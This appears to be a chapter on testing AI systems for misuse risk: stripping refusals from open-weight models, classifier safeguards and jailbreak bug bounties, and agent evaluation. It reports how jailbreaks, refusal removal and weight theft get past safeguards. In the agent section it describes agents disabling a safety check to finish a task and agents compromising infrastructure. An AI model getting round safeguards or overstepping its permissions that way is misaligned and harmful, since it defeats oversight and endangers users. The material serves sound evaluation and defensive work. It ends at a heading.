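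If compliance were 5% with safeguards and 95% without them for both the smallest and largest models, removing the safeguards would raise the smallest model's score from about 0.03 to 0.52 and the largest model's from about 0.04 to 0.81. The gap would be roughly 0.5 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest, but a tester who left the safeguards on would see almost the same score for both. Dombrowski and colleagues found a similar pattern. With safeguards, the score stayed roughly flat as the models grew, apart from one 70-billion-parameter version that complied more often, while the score without safeguards kept rising. They found the same widening gap in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models.

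A model that knows nothing would score 0.24 on this scale if it guessed on every four-choice question, getting 25% right, and complied with 95% of dangerous requests. The gap is therefore better for comparing models than for judging whether any one of them is dangerous. Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that the estimate is too high if the model is less accurate on the dangerous ones. They also caution that two families are too few to establish a general rule, and that neither family had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

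How testers remove the safeguards also affects the result. One of the toolkit's two methods usually lowered scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while the other had almost no effect. A tester who used only the damaging method would be testing a less capable model than real attackers could make from the downloaded weights.

### A published model is a range of possible models

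Anyone who downloads Larch can change it and publish the changed copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should therefore judge an open-weight release as a distribution of possible variants. The November 2026 framework is a joint work by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

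Tse and colleagues divide the people who might use a published model into four groups. Ordinary users run the model unmodified and try jailbreaks that others have posted. Skilled developers can fine-tune it on one machine. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build agents around it. The best-resourced actors have money, computing power and data comparable to those of the model's original developer.

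The groups can also use one another's work. An ordinary user who can't remove Larch's refusals can download a copy from which a professional team has removed them. Let V be all the versions of the weights that a given actor can make or obtain. Using the earlier score S(w, c), the worst case for that actor is the highest S(w′, c) over every version w′ in V and every configuration c the actor can run. When a team posts a stripped copy, V grows for everyone who can download it. Computing power still limits c, because running the largest models takes expensive hardware. For this reason, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors.

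The worst variant matters most for deliberate misuse, but accidents also depend on the common variants, including those made by well-meaning people. A hospital might fine-tune Larch on discharge letters and weaken its refusals without noticing, since fine-tuning on harmless data can erode safety training. If the hospital then uses the model in a public chatbot, its patients will be using a version that Larch's developer never tested.

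Nobody can test every variant. In discussing how to evaluate thousands of models, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that retraining attacks take a lot of computing power. A reasonable sample for Larch would include the released file, a copy with its refusals removed, a copy trained for the specific harm, and one or two copies fine-tuned for ordinary work. Testers should also try a compressed copy, because many people will run one on cheaper hardware.

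Tse and colleagues conclude from this that a capability a developer can tolerate behind an API may be too dangerous to publish, because classifiers and account rules no longer reduce the risk. They also conclude that a developer can release a model in stages. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. This gives testers time to find problems while the developer can still withhold the weights.

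A group able to steal Larch's weights is probably well resourced and may prefer to keep them to itself. The developer can then concentrate on what one capable attacker could build, though it can't assume that the weights won't leak again. It should also check where it keeps its helpful-only version, because a thief who takes that copy doesn't need to remove any refusals.

### What filtering the training data achieves

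Since attackers can undo refusal training, some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights by removing documents on subjects such as pathogens from the training data. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defences. They report recent studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted malicious fine-tuning much better than models patched after training, without doing worse on unrelated tasks. Methods that try to remove knowledge from a trained model work less well, because they tend to obscure the knowledge and further training can bring it back.

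The gpt-oss study found less benefit from filtering training data. OpenAI had filtered the model's data for hazardous biology and also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data hadn't been cut in that way. After they removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. The two findings are compatible, because a model can still learn a subject from half as many articles but has to get the knowledge elsewhere if all of them are removed.

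Filtering training data limits what a model learns, but the model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it or that it finds through a search engine. A filtered Larch might fail a virology exam and then pass once it has a web browser or a folder of papers. Testers should therefore give a filtered model the documents that an attacker would. If they test it without those documents, they will overestimate how much protection filtering provides.

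Developers also have to filter training data before anyone knows exactly what the model will be able to do. Tse and colleagues note that researchers haven't established which training content produces which capabilities. Some dangerous abilities may come from combining ordinary chemistry knowledge with good reasoning, and a developer can't filter those out without making the model much less useful.

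### A low score is only a lower bound

Every result so far depends on elicitation. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives separate low- and high-elicitation forecasts for agents on software, cybersecurity and AI research tasks. Wallace and colleagues changed the weights as well as the scaffolds and prompts, but they still list several ways they may have fallen short of the model's maximum capability.

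Their training data was fairly small. The cybersecurity data, for example, contained many cryptography puzzles but no examples of real flaws that the software's makers didn't yet know about. Their scaffolds were basic, although other researchers had improved results by letting one agent delegate work to others. They also didn't try adding the filtered documents back to the training data, which an attacker who had them might do.

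In cybersecurity, they also tried a different kind of training, had the model choose the best of several possible next steps, and gave it more attempts. None of the extra training or scaffolding methods added more than four percentage points. A low score is better evidence of limited ability after several serious efforts to raise it than after one. But many failures came from the model managing its time badly, misusing tools or giving up too early, and a better scaffold might fix some of those.

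The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the threat model. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional cybersecurity set. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer could make that many, but an attacker trying to stay unnoticed inside a company's network couldn't, because failed attempts set off alarms.

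A report on bare weights should state what the testers spent, which scaffolds they built, how many attempts they allowed and when they stopped improving. Without those details, a finding of no dangerous capability means little. If the weights are published, the report should also date the finding.

### Limits set by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limiting AI development by a measurement taken on the model at an even earlier stage. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, before anyone teaches it to refuse. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts. If a text has n tokens and the model gave each token that actually came next the probability p, then

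perplexity = exp(−average of ln p over the n tokens)

Suppose a model gives the first token of a two-token text a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, which means it was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might give both tokens 1/2, for a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

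The original case comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so we should track progress in prediction. He expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, close to that of the better model in the example, in a passage quoted at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He proposes that developers agree not to cross certain limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

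OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea a week later. They want labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. They call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

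Perplexity has advantages as a measurement of weights. It requires no dangerous questions, refusals don't affect it, and a developer can calculate it before building any product. It can also show progress that a count of computing power can miss. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold California uses, in a single training run. Cotra and Denain (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and about seven times as fast after that.

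Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it doesn't reflect what a model learns from RL after pretraining. Kaplan supports this with scores on AECI, Anthropic's index of general capability, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets beside the losses:

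| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's published curve also puts GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 close together, despite almost three years of progress between them.

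Kaplan's second objection is that labs can shift the number by changing how they train the model or format the test. Even honest labs have trouble comparing their numbers. Each has used its own code as the test text, so only the trends are comparable. They also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1/16. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 16. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4. Davidmanheim raises this problem because Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Labs could fix both problems by measuring loss per character on a shared text, though they would have to keep that text out of everyone's training data.

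*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a model with lower perplexity doesn't necessarily make more correct predictions. Suppose two models each choose between two tokens ten times. The first assigns the right token a probability of 51% every time, so its top choice is always correct, and its perplexity is about 1.96. The second assigns the right token 99% nine times and 40% once, so it gets one choice wrong, but its perplexity is lower, at about 1.11.

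The third drawback is that if labs can't improve pretraining past a limit, they will put more effort into RL, which Kaplan considers potentially more dangerous. A model trained with RL can learn to cheat to get rewards. Anthropic also points out that labs could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against a limit based on loss alone, but weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, which already allowed for other measurements. Kaplan would combine several measurements, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The two still disagree mostly about how much loss should count relative to the other measurements.

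For someone deciding whether to publish a model, perplexity is a poor substitute for the attacks described earlier. An attacker can apply RL to a downloaded model, as Wallace and colleagues did, and the original pretraining loss won't show what the resulting model can do. Perplexity also doesn't measure any particular harm. OpenAI calculated its figures on code, and a model trained without virology papers could predict code as well as one trained with them.

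### What a test of the weights leaves out

Testing the weights gives the same result for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, because they differ only in their safeguards. A developer that published only the helpful-only result would make its service look as dangerous as the weights without safeguards, and would not learn whether its classifiers work.

Neither the gpt-oss study nor the Safety Gap Toolkit measured uplift. The models answered questions or worked through tasks by themselves, so a model with a given score could help a novice much more or much less than it helps an expert.

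The score also leaves out how many people will use the model. If one user in 100,000 tries to cause a particular harm, a model with ten million users will have about a hundred such users, while one with a thousand users will probably have none. The number of users matters less for rare catastrophes, where a single capable attacker may be enough, but for fraud or harassment it can matter more than a few points of capability.

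A test of one model's weights cannot show what an attacker would do without those weights, so OpenAI compared gpt-oss with models that anyone could already download.

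## Testing the deployed system with its safeguards switched on

Larch's developer can open an API without relying on a classifier if tests of the weights show that the model is too weak to help anyone make a pathogen. If Larch is strong enough to help, the case for releasing it depends on its safeguards, so evaluators need to test the safeguarded system. The threat is a customer who reaches Larch through the developer's own service and can't switch the safeguards off, but may find a way past them.

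*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, an August 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, says a developer can argue that an AI system is safe by showing either that it lacks dangerous capabilities or that it is safe even if it has them. Until about May, companies had relied on the first argument. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all accepted that their strongest models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons, and said that their safeguards prevented this.

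According to the blog, the evidence for this was uneven. OpenAI and especially Anthropic had outlined their classifiers and published decent evidence that they worked, though not a full safety case. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its safeguards, and xAI said it used "filters" without explaining what they were. Even where the protections looked adequate, outsiders couldn't tell whether they were running all the time. These judgments are more than a year old, but anyone reading a safeguard test should still check whether the tested protections are always running.

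Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes the second argument. It sets a threshold for models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce and use chemical or biological weapons. Past that threshold, Anthropic thinks a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the developer's products or stealing the model's weights. A test of the safeguarded system supports only the part about products. The developer still needs the helpful-only test to know how much harm a failed safeguard could allow.

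### The layers, from the model outwards

Refusal training, the innermost safeguard, handles plain requests well but does much worse against jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) collected jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons and found that a model with no classifiers refused only 14% of them.

The next safeguards are classifiers. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic's output classifier estimates after every token how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and can stop the model mid-sentence. Each classifier produces a score, and the developer sets the threshold at which it blocks. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate users.

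Anthropic trains its classifiers using a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content written in ordinary language. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A helpful-only model generates thousands of examples of both kinds of content, and the classifiers learn from them. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list and retrain the classifiers.

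A classifier of this kind checks one exchange at a time. Monitoring across an account looks for patterns over days or weeks, such as a customer who keeps rewording the same blocked question. It often detects misuse too late to stop a particular answer, but the developer can then ban the customer to prevent more. A ban is less effective when it is easy to open another account.

Finally, testers should treat deliberate exemptions from safeguards as part of the system. A vaccine laboratory, for example, has good reasons to ask questions that a biology classifier would block, so Anthropic's policy exempts trusted users from some classifiers.

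### Different customers, different systems

These layers rarely apply to everyone equally. For Larch, they might look like this:

| Who is using Larch | Refusal training | Biology classifier | Account monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone on the free chat site | On | On | On |
| A firm that built an app on the API | On | On | On, but the firm's users all share one account |
| A vaccine laboratory with an exemption | On | Off | On |
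| The developer's own staff, with the helpful-only version | Off | Off | Depends on the company's internal logs |

A red-teaming result from the free chat site applies to the first row. It might apply to the second if the developer can tell the app's users apart, but it is no evidence about the third.

Anthropic sells access in roughly this way. Organisations that want Mythos 5.2 for biomedical or cybersecurity work apply through a separate verification programme for each field. An attacker could lie on the application or steal an approved laboratory's password. Testers should therefore attack the approval process as well, by submitting false applications and checking whether an exemption for biology also unlocks cybersecurity. If a determined impostor can get approved, the developer has to make its safety case for the system without the biology classifier.

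### When two layers miss the same attacks

Developers often defend layered safeguards by saying that an attack has to get through all of them. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail on the same attacks. For two layers,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose a system has two layers of safeguards, and each misses 5% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.25% of attacks (0.05 × 0.05) get past both, or 25 out of 10,000. If both layers miss exactly the same attacks, the second adds nothing and 5% get through, or 500 out of 10,000. If the second layer misses 30% of the attacks that get past the first, 1.5% get through, or 150 out of 10,000.

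Testing each layer separately gives the two 5% figures but can't distinguish these cases. Testers have to send the same attacks through the whole system and record which layers would have caught each one.

Classifiers trained on similar examples are likely to share blind spots. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. They compared two ordinary classifiers, which read the text, with a probe, a classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity and needs very little compute. The two ordinary classifiers' scores were more alike than those of the probe and an ordinary classifier. Combining the probe with one ordinary classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two ordinary classifiers. A second layer adds more protection when it works differently from the first, even if it is no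 better by itself.

Real attackers also make repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 0.25% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 400 has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about 2.5% for someone whose account is closed after ten. Closing the account reduces the attacker's chance of success more than halving the classifiers' error rate would, but an attacker who can open 40 accounts can still make all 400 attempts.

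### Forty thousand false alarms

Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier's flags are hard to act on. Suppose Larch gets 10 million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest, which is close to what Sharma and colleagues measured for one of their systems. Each day, it would flag 95 harmful requests and about 40,000 harmless ones.

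True alarms: 0.95 × 100 = 95

False alarms: 0.004 × 9,999,900 ≈ 40,000

Only about one flagged request in 420 is harmful. If reviewers spent one minute on each flagged request, the developer would need more than 80 of them working full days. The developer can reasonably block all flagged requests automatically, since a customer who made a harmless request loses only one answer. Banning customers after one flag would be harder to justify, because it would penalize them for about 420 harmless requests for every harmful one.

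Reviewing accounts makes this much easier. Suppose the 10 million requests come from a million accounts sending about ten each, and the 100 harmful ones come from five accounts sending 20 each. Reviewers look only at accounts with three or more flags. An ordinary account has about a 7.5 in a million chance of getting three false flags in ten requests, so roughly eight innocent accounts reach the reviewers, along with all five harmful ones. More than a third of the 13 accounts they read are therefore harmful.

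This is too optimistic, because false alarms don't occur at random. A virologist may trigger the same false alarm every day. An attacker who spreads 100 requests over 100 accounts will never reach three flags on any of them. Testers should still measure how well the account review works, using staged accounts on which they imitate attackers and others on which they imitate virologists.

The average false-alarm rate also doesn't show which users get the false alarms. If 1% of Larch's requests are about biology and all the false alarms fall on those, a 0.4% rate overall means the classifier wrongly blocks 40% of biology requests. A developer that reports only the average could have a system that is nearly useless to biologists.

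### Paying 405 people to break a prototype

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic ran one of the largest public tests of this kind. They invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. To win, testers needed a single method that got the system to answer all ten of a set of harmful questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

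No tester managed it, though Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the testers spent about 4,700 hours, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. No tester got answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's to more than six questions, though some harmful information did get out.

One entry looked like a winner at first, but the service had kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the answer. The classifier had worked, but the software around it hadn't stopped the output in time. Testers who examined only the classifier's scores would have missed this, which is a good reason to test the system as customers use it.

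The prototype refused too many ordinary requests to be practical. Sharma and colleagues then built improved classifiers with a new constitution covering chemical weapons, and ran automated tests on jailbreaks kept out of the training data. The system refused over 95% of these attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate on real claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the system by 23.7%.

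Human testers spent thousands of hours attacking the strict prototype, but the low refusal rate belongs to the later version, which faced only automated tests. People sometimes quote these results together, as if one system had survived the human attacks while refusing hardly anyone.

### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, later tested four designs with human attackers. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

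| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| A probe that passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

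The last design is the one Cunningham and colleagues consider ready for production. The probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the classifier, and the decision on that traffic then depends on both. This design uses 3.5% as much computing as the oldest one. In an estimated 1,736 hours of work, human testers found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no method that worked on all eight questions.

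The savings are clear, but the gain in safety is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the production design were as vulnerable as the one before it, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and testers would find one or none about 48% of the time. If it were as vulnerable as the oldest design, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. Both percentages assume that discoveries are independent and occur at a constant rate. The test is therefore some evidence that the production design is less vulnerable than the oldest, but almost no evidence that it is less vulnerable than its immediate predecessor. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and payments partway through the series, which makes the rows harder to compare.

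Results also depend on who attacks the system. In the paid programme, nobody found a method that worked on every question against the third design, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools. A failed attack, like a failed attempt at elicitation, shows only what those testers could do with the time and tools they had. Anthropic's policy includes a plan to make its own testers better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug-bounty participants combined.

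In another respect, the test was harder on the system than real use would be. The testers averaged about 114 attempts an hour, or about 3,400 in 30 hours. A customer who sent suspicious requests at that rate from one account should lose it long before then. The test mostly measured the classifiers and doesn't show how much protection account monitoring and bans would add.

### The UK institute's tests

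Developers have a stake in how these tests come out, so results from outsiders are especially useful. The UK government's AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems since 2023, and it attacks many of them with the companies' cooperation.

It has also published advice on how to test safeguards. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* (2025) proposes five principles that form a step-by-step plan. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, published a few months later, adds an example of a safety case for safeguards against misuse.

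A useful plan for Larch would start with a requirement that a test could show it fails to meet. The developer might require that no expert with an ordinary account can get detailed answers to most of a fixed set of pathogen questions in under 100 hours. "Larch has robust safeguards" wouldn't work as a requirement, because no test result would contradict it. The developer would then list the layers of safeguards meant to meet the requirement, have people attack those layers in combination, and decide in advance what would trigger a new test after release.

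According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tried, but the effort this took had changed. Getting answers to forbidden biology questions took an expert ten minutes on one leading system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on another released six months later.

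In the ten-minute case, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour case required inventing a new attack. If somebody publishes a seven-hour attack and the developer doesn't fix the weakness it uses, the next person may need only ten minutes. Reports of expert hours should therefore include how quickly the developer finds and fixes weaknesses. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a comparable attack, but a novice can use one that somebody else has posted.

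The improvement was also uneven. Some recent systems fell to basic, widely known jailbreaks. Systems with strong safeguards for biology often had much weaker ones for other subjects, and sometimes answered forbidden requests without any jailbreak. Services that let customers fine-tune a model, or that leave out some safeguards, can have weaknesses of their own. General capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness across the models in a public attack competition. The institute thinks the main factor is how much effort a company puts into its safeguards, so a developer can't assume that Larch 2 will be harder to attack than Larch 1.

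Expert hours may also be becoming a less meaningful measure. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Testers now need to report computing costs and the number of attempts alongside human time.

### How much help a successful attacker gets

An attacker who gets past the safeguards doesn't necessarily gain the full abilities of the helpful-only model, because the jailbreak can make the model less capable.

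Cunningham and colleagues measured how much two attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four possible answers each. The model scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Guessing would score about 25%, so the first attack left the model with about 15% of its advantage over guessing, and the second with about half.

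The UK institute found that jailbreaking reduced the model's ability much less. Its universal jailbreaks extracted forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Both findings can be true because they concern different attacks, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce the model's ability less. A developer can't count on this loss of ability as a layer of protection. Testers should have experts grade the answers that get past the safeguards. Where that isn't possible, they should assume that the attacker gets the same answers the helpful-only model would give.

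Safeguards can divert users to another model, and the help they still get then depends on what that model can do. Anthropic (2026) released Claude Fable 5 in June, with Mythos 5 as the less restricted configuration. CyberScoop, a computer security news site, considered what would happen if the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all of Fable users' questions on biology and cybersecurity. On a test of writing programs that exploit software flaws, Opus 4.8 averaged about 5 points out of 16, while Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, scored closer to 10. Diverted users would therefore still get considerable help with hacking.

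The September card for the 5.1 models reports tests of both configurations, and the results have to be read together. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 matches or beats Mythos 5 in cybersecurity and substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all the card's cybersecurity tests. Those scores show what the weights can do with looser safeguards. An attacker on the public service gets less capability than that, if paddo is right that the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 reached only the fallback model. But the Fable results alone wouldn't show what capabilities a leak of the weights could release.

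### Routes around the safeguards

When a safeguarded system tests well, the security of its weights matters more, because stealing them becomes the easier way to misuse the model. The AI Lab Watch post noted in 2025 that Anthropic claimed protection against organised cybercrime groups, but its standard excluded many insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. The author considered this a serious gap because many outside hackers can break into an insider's account.

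The developer can also change the safeguards after the test. In July 2026, Fable 5 returned with a new classifier after a jailbreak had prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks that jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. This figure covers only one known technique, and a new one could get past the classifier much more often. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five weeks later, Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% to cut false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

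The 85% cut in blocks may have weakened protection very little if nearly all of those blocks had fallen on innocent biologists. The June test results can't settle this, because they cover the system before either change. A developer should keep its old attacks, rerun them after every change to the safeguards, and pay for new ones after a large change.

Harmful use is harder to test for when the requests look innocent. The phishing email is one example. Someone planning to culture a pathogen may also need much ordinary laboratory advice. The Anthropic studies scored answers to openly dangerous questions, so they don't show how far someone could get by asking only questions the safeguards allow. Testers could measure this by running an uplift study on the safeguarded system, using a harmless laboratory task about as difficult as culturing a pathogen.

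Even excellent safeguards on Larch could change very little about what an attacker can do, because an attacker they block can try another company's system. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, compared four companies' systems in July 2026 and found that two withstood attack, while the other two could each be broken for under $300.

The UK institute still sees value in defending the strongest and most widely used systems well, because this gives governments and companies time to prepare before dangerous help becomes easily and widely available. The delay may be short, since open models were only four to eight months behind closed ones when the institute published its trends report.

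## Testing agents with the tools and access they will have

A chat model does harm mostly through what people do with its answers, but an agent takes actions itself, so even an innocent request can end badly. A manager might ask Larch to get a failing program working by Friday, and Larch might do so by switching off the safety check that kept failing. A classifier for dangerous biology wouldn't flag the request, because the manager didn't ask for anything dangerous.

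The unit to test for this kind of harm is the agent as deployed, including its weights, scaffold, instructions, permissions, network connection, monitoring, and any other agents it can reach.

### What access adds to the same weights

If the manager makes that request in a chat window, Larch can only suggest removing the check, and an engineer may reject the suggestion. With tools, Larch can remove the check directly. If it also has the engineer's passwords and keys, it can remove the check from the version that customers use, and the company's records will list the change under the engineer's name.

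A mistake can persist in an agent's memory. If Larch saves a note that the check is safe to skip, it may read the note next week and skip the check in another project. An attacker who gets one false note into its memory can affect many later tasks.

Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong and change how it goes wrong. Unlike a model that answers only once, an agent that fails with 20 hours left can try something less acceptable. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's account of its agents' attack in July, reports that some agents pursued riskier strategies as they put more reasoning into tasks they couldn't solve.

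Copies matter because they share the same weights and may all make the same mistake, whereas human engineers will make different ones. If a thousand copies of Larch face the same broken check, they may all switch it off on the same afternoon.

### Inside the company that built the model

A developer's internal use of its models is a separate deployment from the public product. It often starts earlier and may involve different weights. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes an unreleased Anthropic model, more capable than Claude Mythos 5, that the company's staff "heavily used" to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Someone testing Anthropic's public products that August would have learned little about this model.

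An internal agent may also have access that no customer's agent gets, such as the code that trains the next model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses internal and external use separately, and judges catastrophic harm from misalignment to be less likely in external use. Misalignment here means a tendency to pursue aims or use methods that the developer didn't intend.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also running without the protections OpenAI puts around its products. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during the same kind of exercise, and found that using the public ChatGPT's scaffold and system prompt can reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. Testing only the product configuration could have missed nearly all of this behaviour, and testing only the internal configuration would have exaggerated the risk to customers.

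METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an external pilot assessment of misalignment risks from the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

### What to fix and write down

An agent's test result applies to one configuration, so testers have to fix that configuration and record it. For Larch's internal deployment, the record should cover at least the following:

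| Setting | What to record |
|---|---|
| Permissions | Every file, account and command the agent can reach, and whether it can change its own logs or monitors |
| Network connection | What the agent can connect to, according to attempts made from inside the sandbox |
| Scaffold | Tools, memory, time and spending limits, and how the agent can stop or ask for help |
| Instructions | The exact system prompt and task, what they forbid, and whether the task has a permitted solution |
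| Number of agents | How many run at once, which systems they share, and whether they can leave messages there |
| Monitoring | What it reads, how quickly it reacts, whether it can block an action, and who gets the alarm |

The record should also include the exact version of the weights. If Larch later gets a new permission, the testers should repeat at least the parts of the test that the permission could affect.

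A test run of an agent is itself a deployment and can hurt people outside the test. Testers who switch off refusals and classifiers should still leave on the sandbox and monitoring, which protect those people.

### One chance in a thousand

Suppose each run of Larch has a 0.1% chance of serious misbehaviour, such as deleting a customer's records. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one case in n runs is

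1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

| Runs | Chance of at least one case | Average number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

At a rate of 0.1%, a company that starts 10,000 runs a day would see about ten cases daily, while a tester who tried 100 runs would probably see none. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 runs without a case, since 0.999^3000 is about 5%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a case.

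Few testers have the resources for that many long runs, but they can choose conditions that make misbehaviour more likely, such as impossible tasks or tempting shortcuts. This finds problems faster, but the resulting rate doesn't describe ordinary work and can't be used in the formula as if it did.

The formula also assumes that the outcome of one run gives no information about the others. Runs that share a cause, such as the same broken task, violate this assumption even if the agents never communicate, and communication between agents can violate it completely.

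Suppose 1,000 agents each run once, and each has a 0.1% chance of misbehaving. If the runs are independent, usually zero, one or two agents will misbehave, and the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. If the agents instead influence one another so strongly that either all of them misbehave or none do, the average is still one case per 1,000 runs, but there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 misbehave. A company can probably recover from losing one customer's records, but perhaps not from losing a thousand customers' records at once.

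Communication can also raise the average rate, because agents working together can do things that none of them could do alone. Testing one agent at a time would then underestimate that rate.

### OpenAI's 1,200 agents

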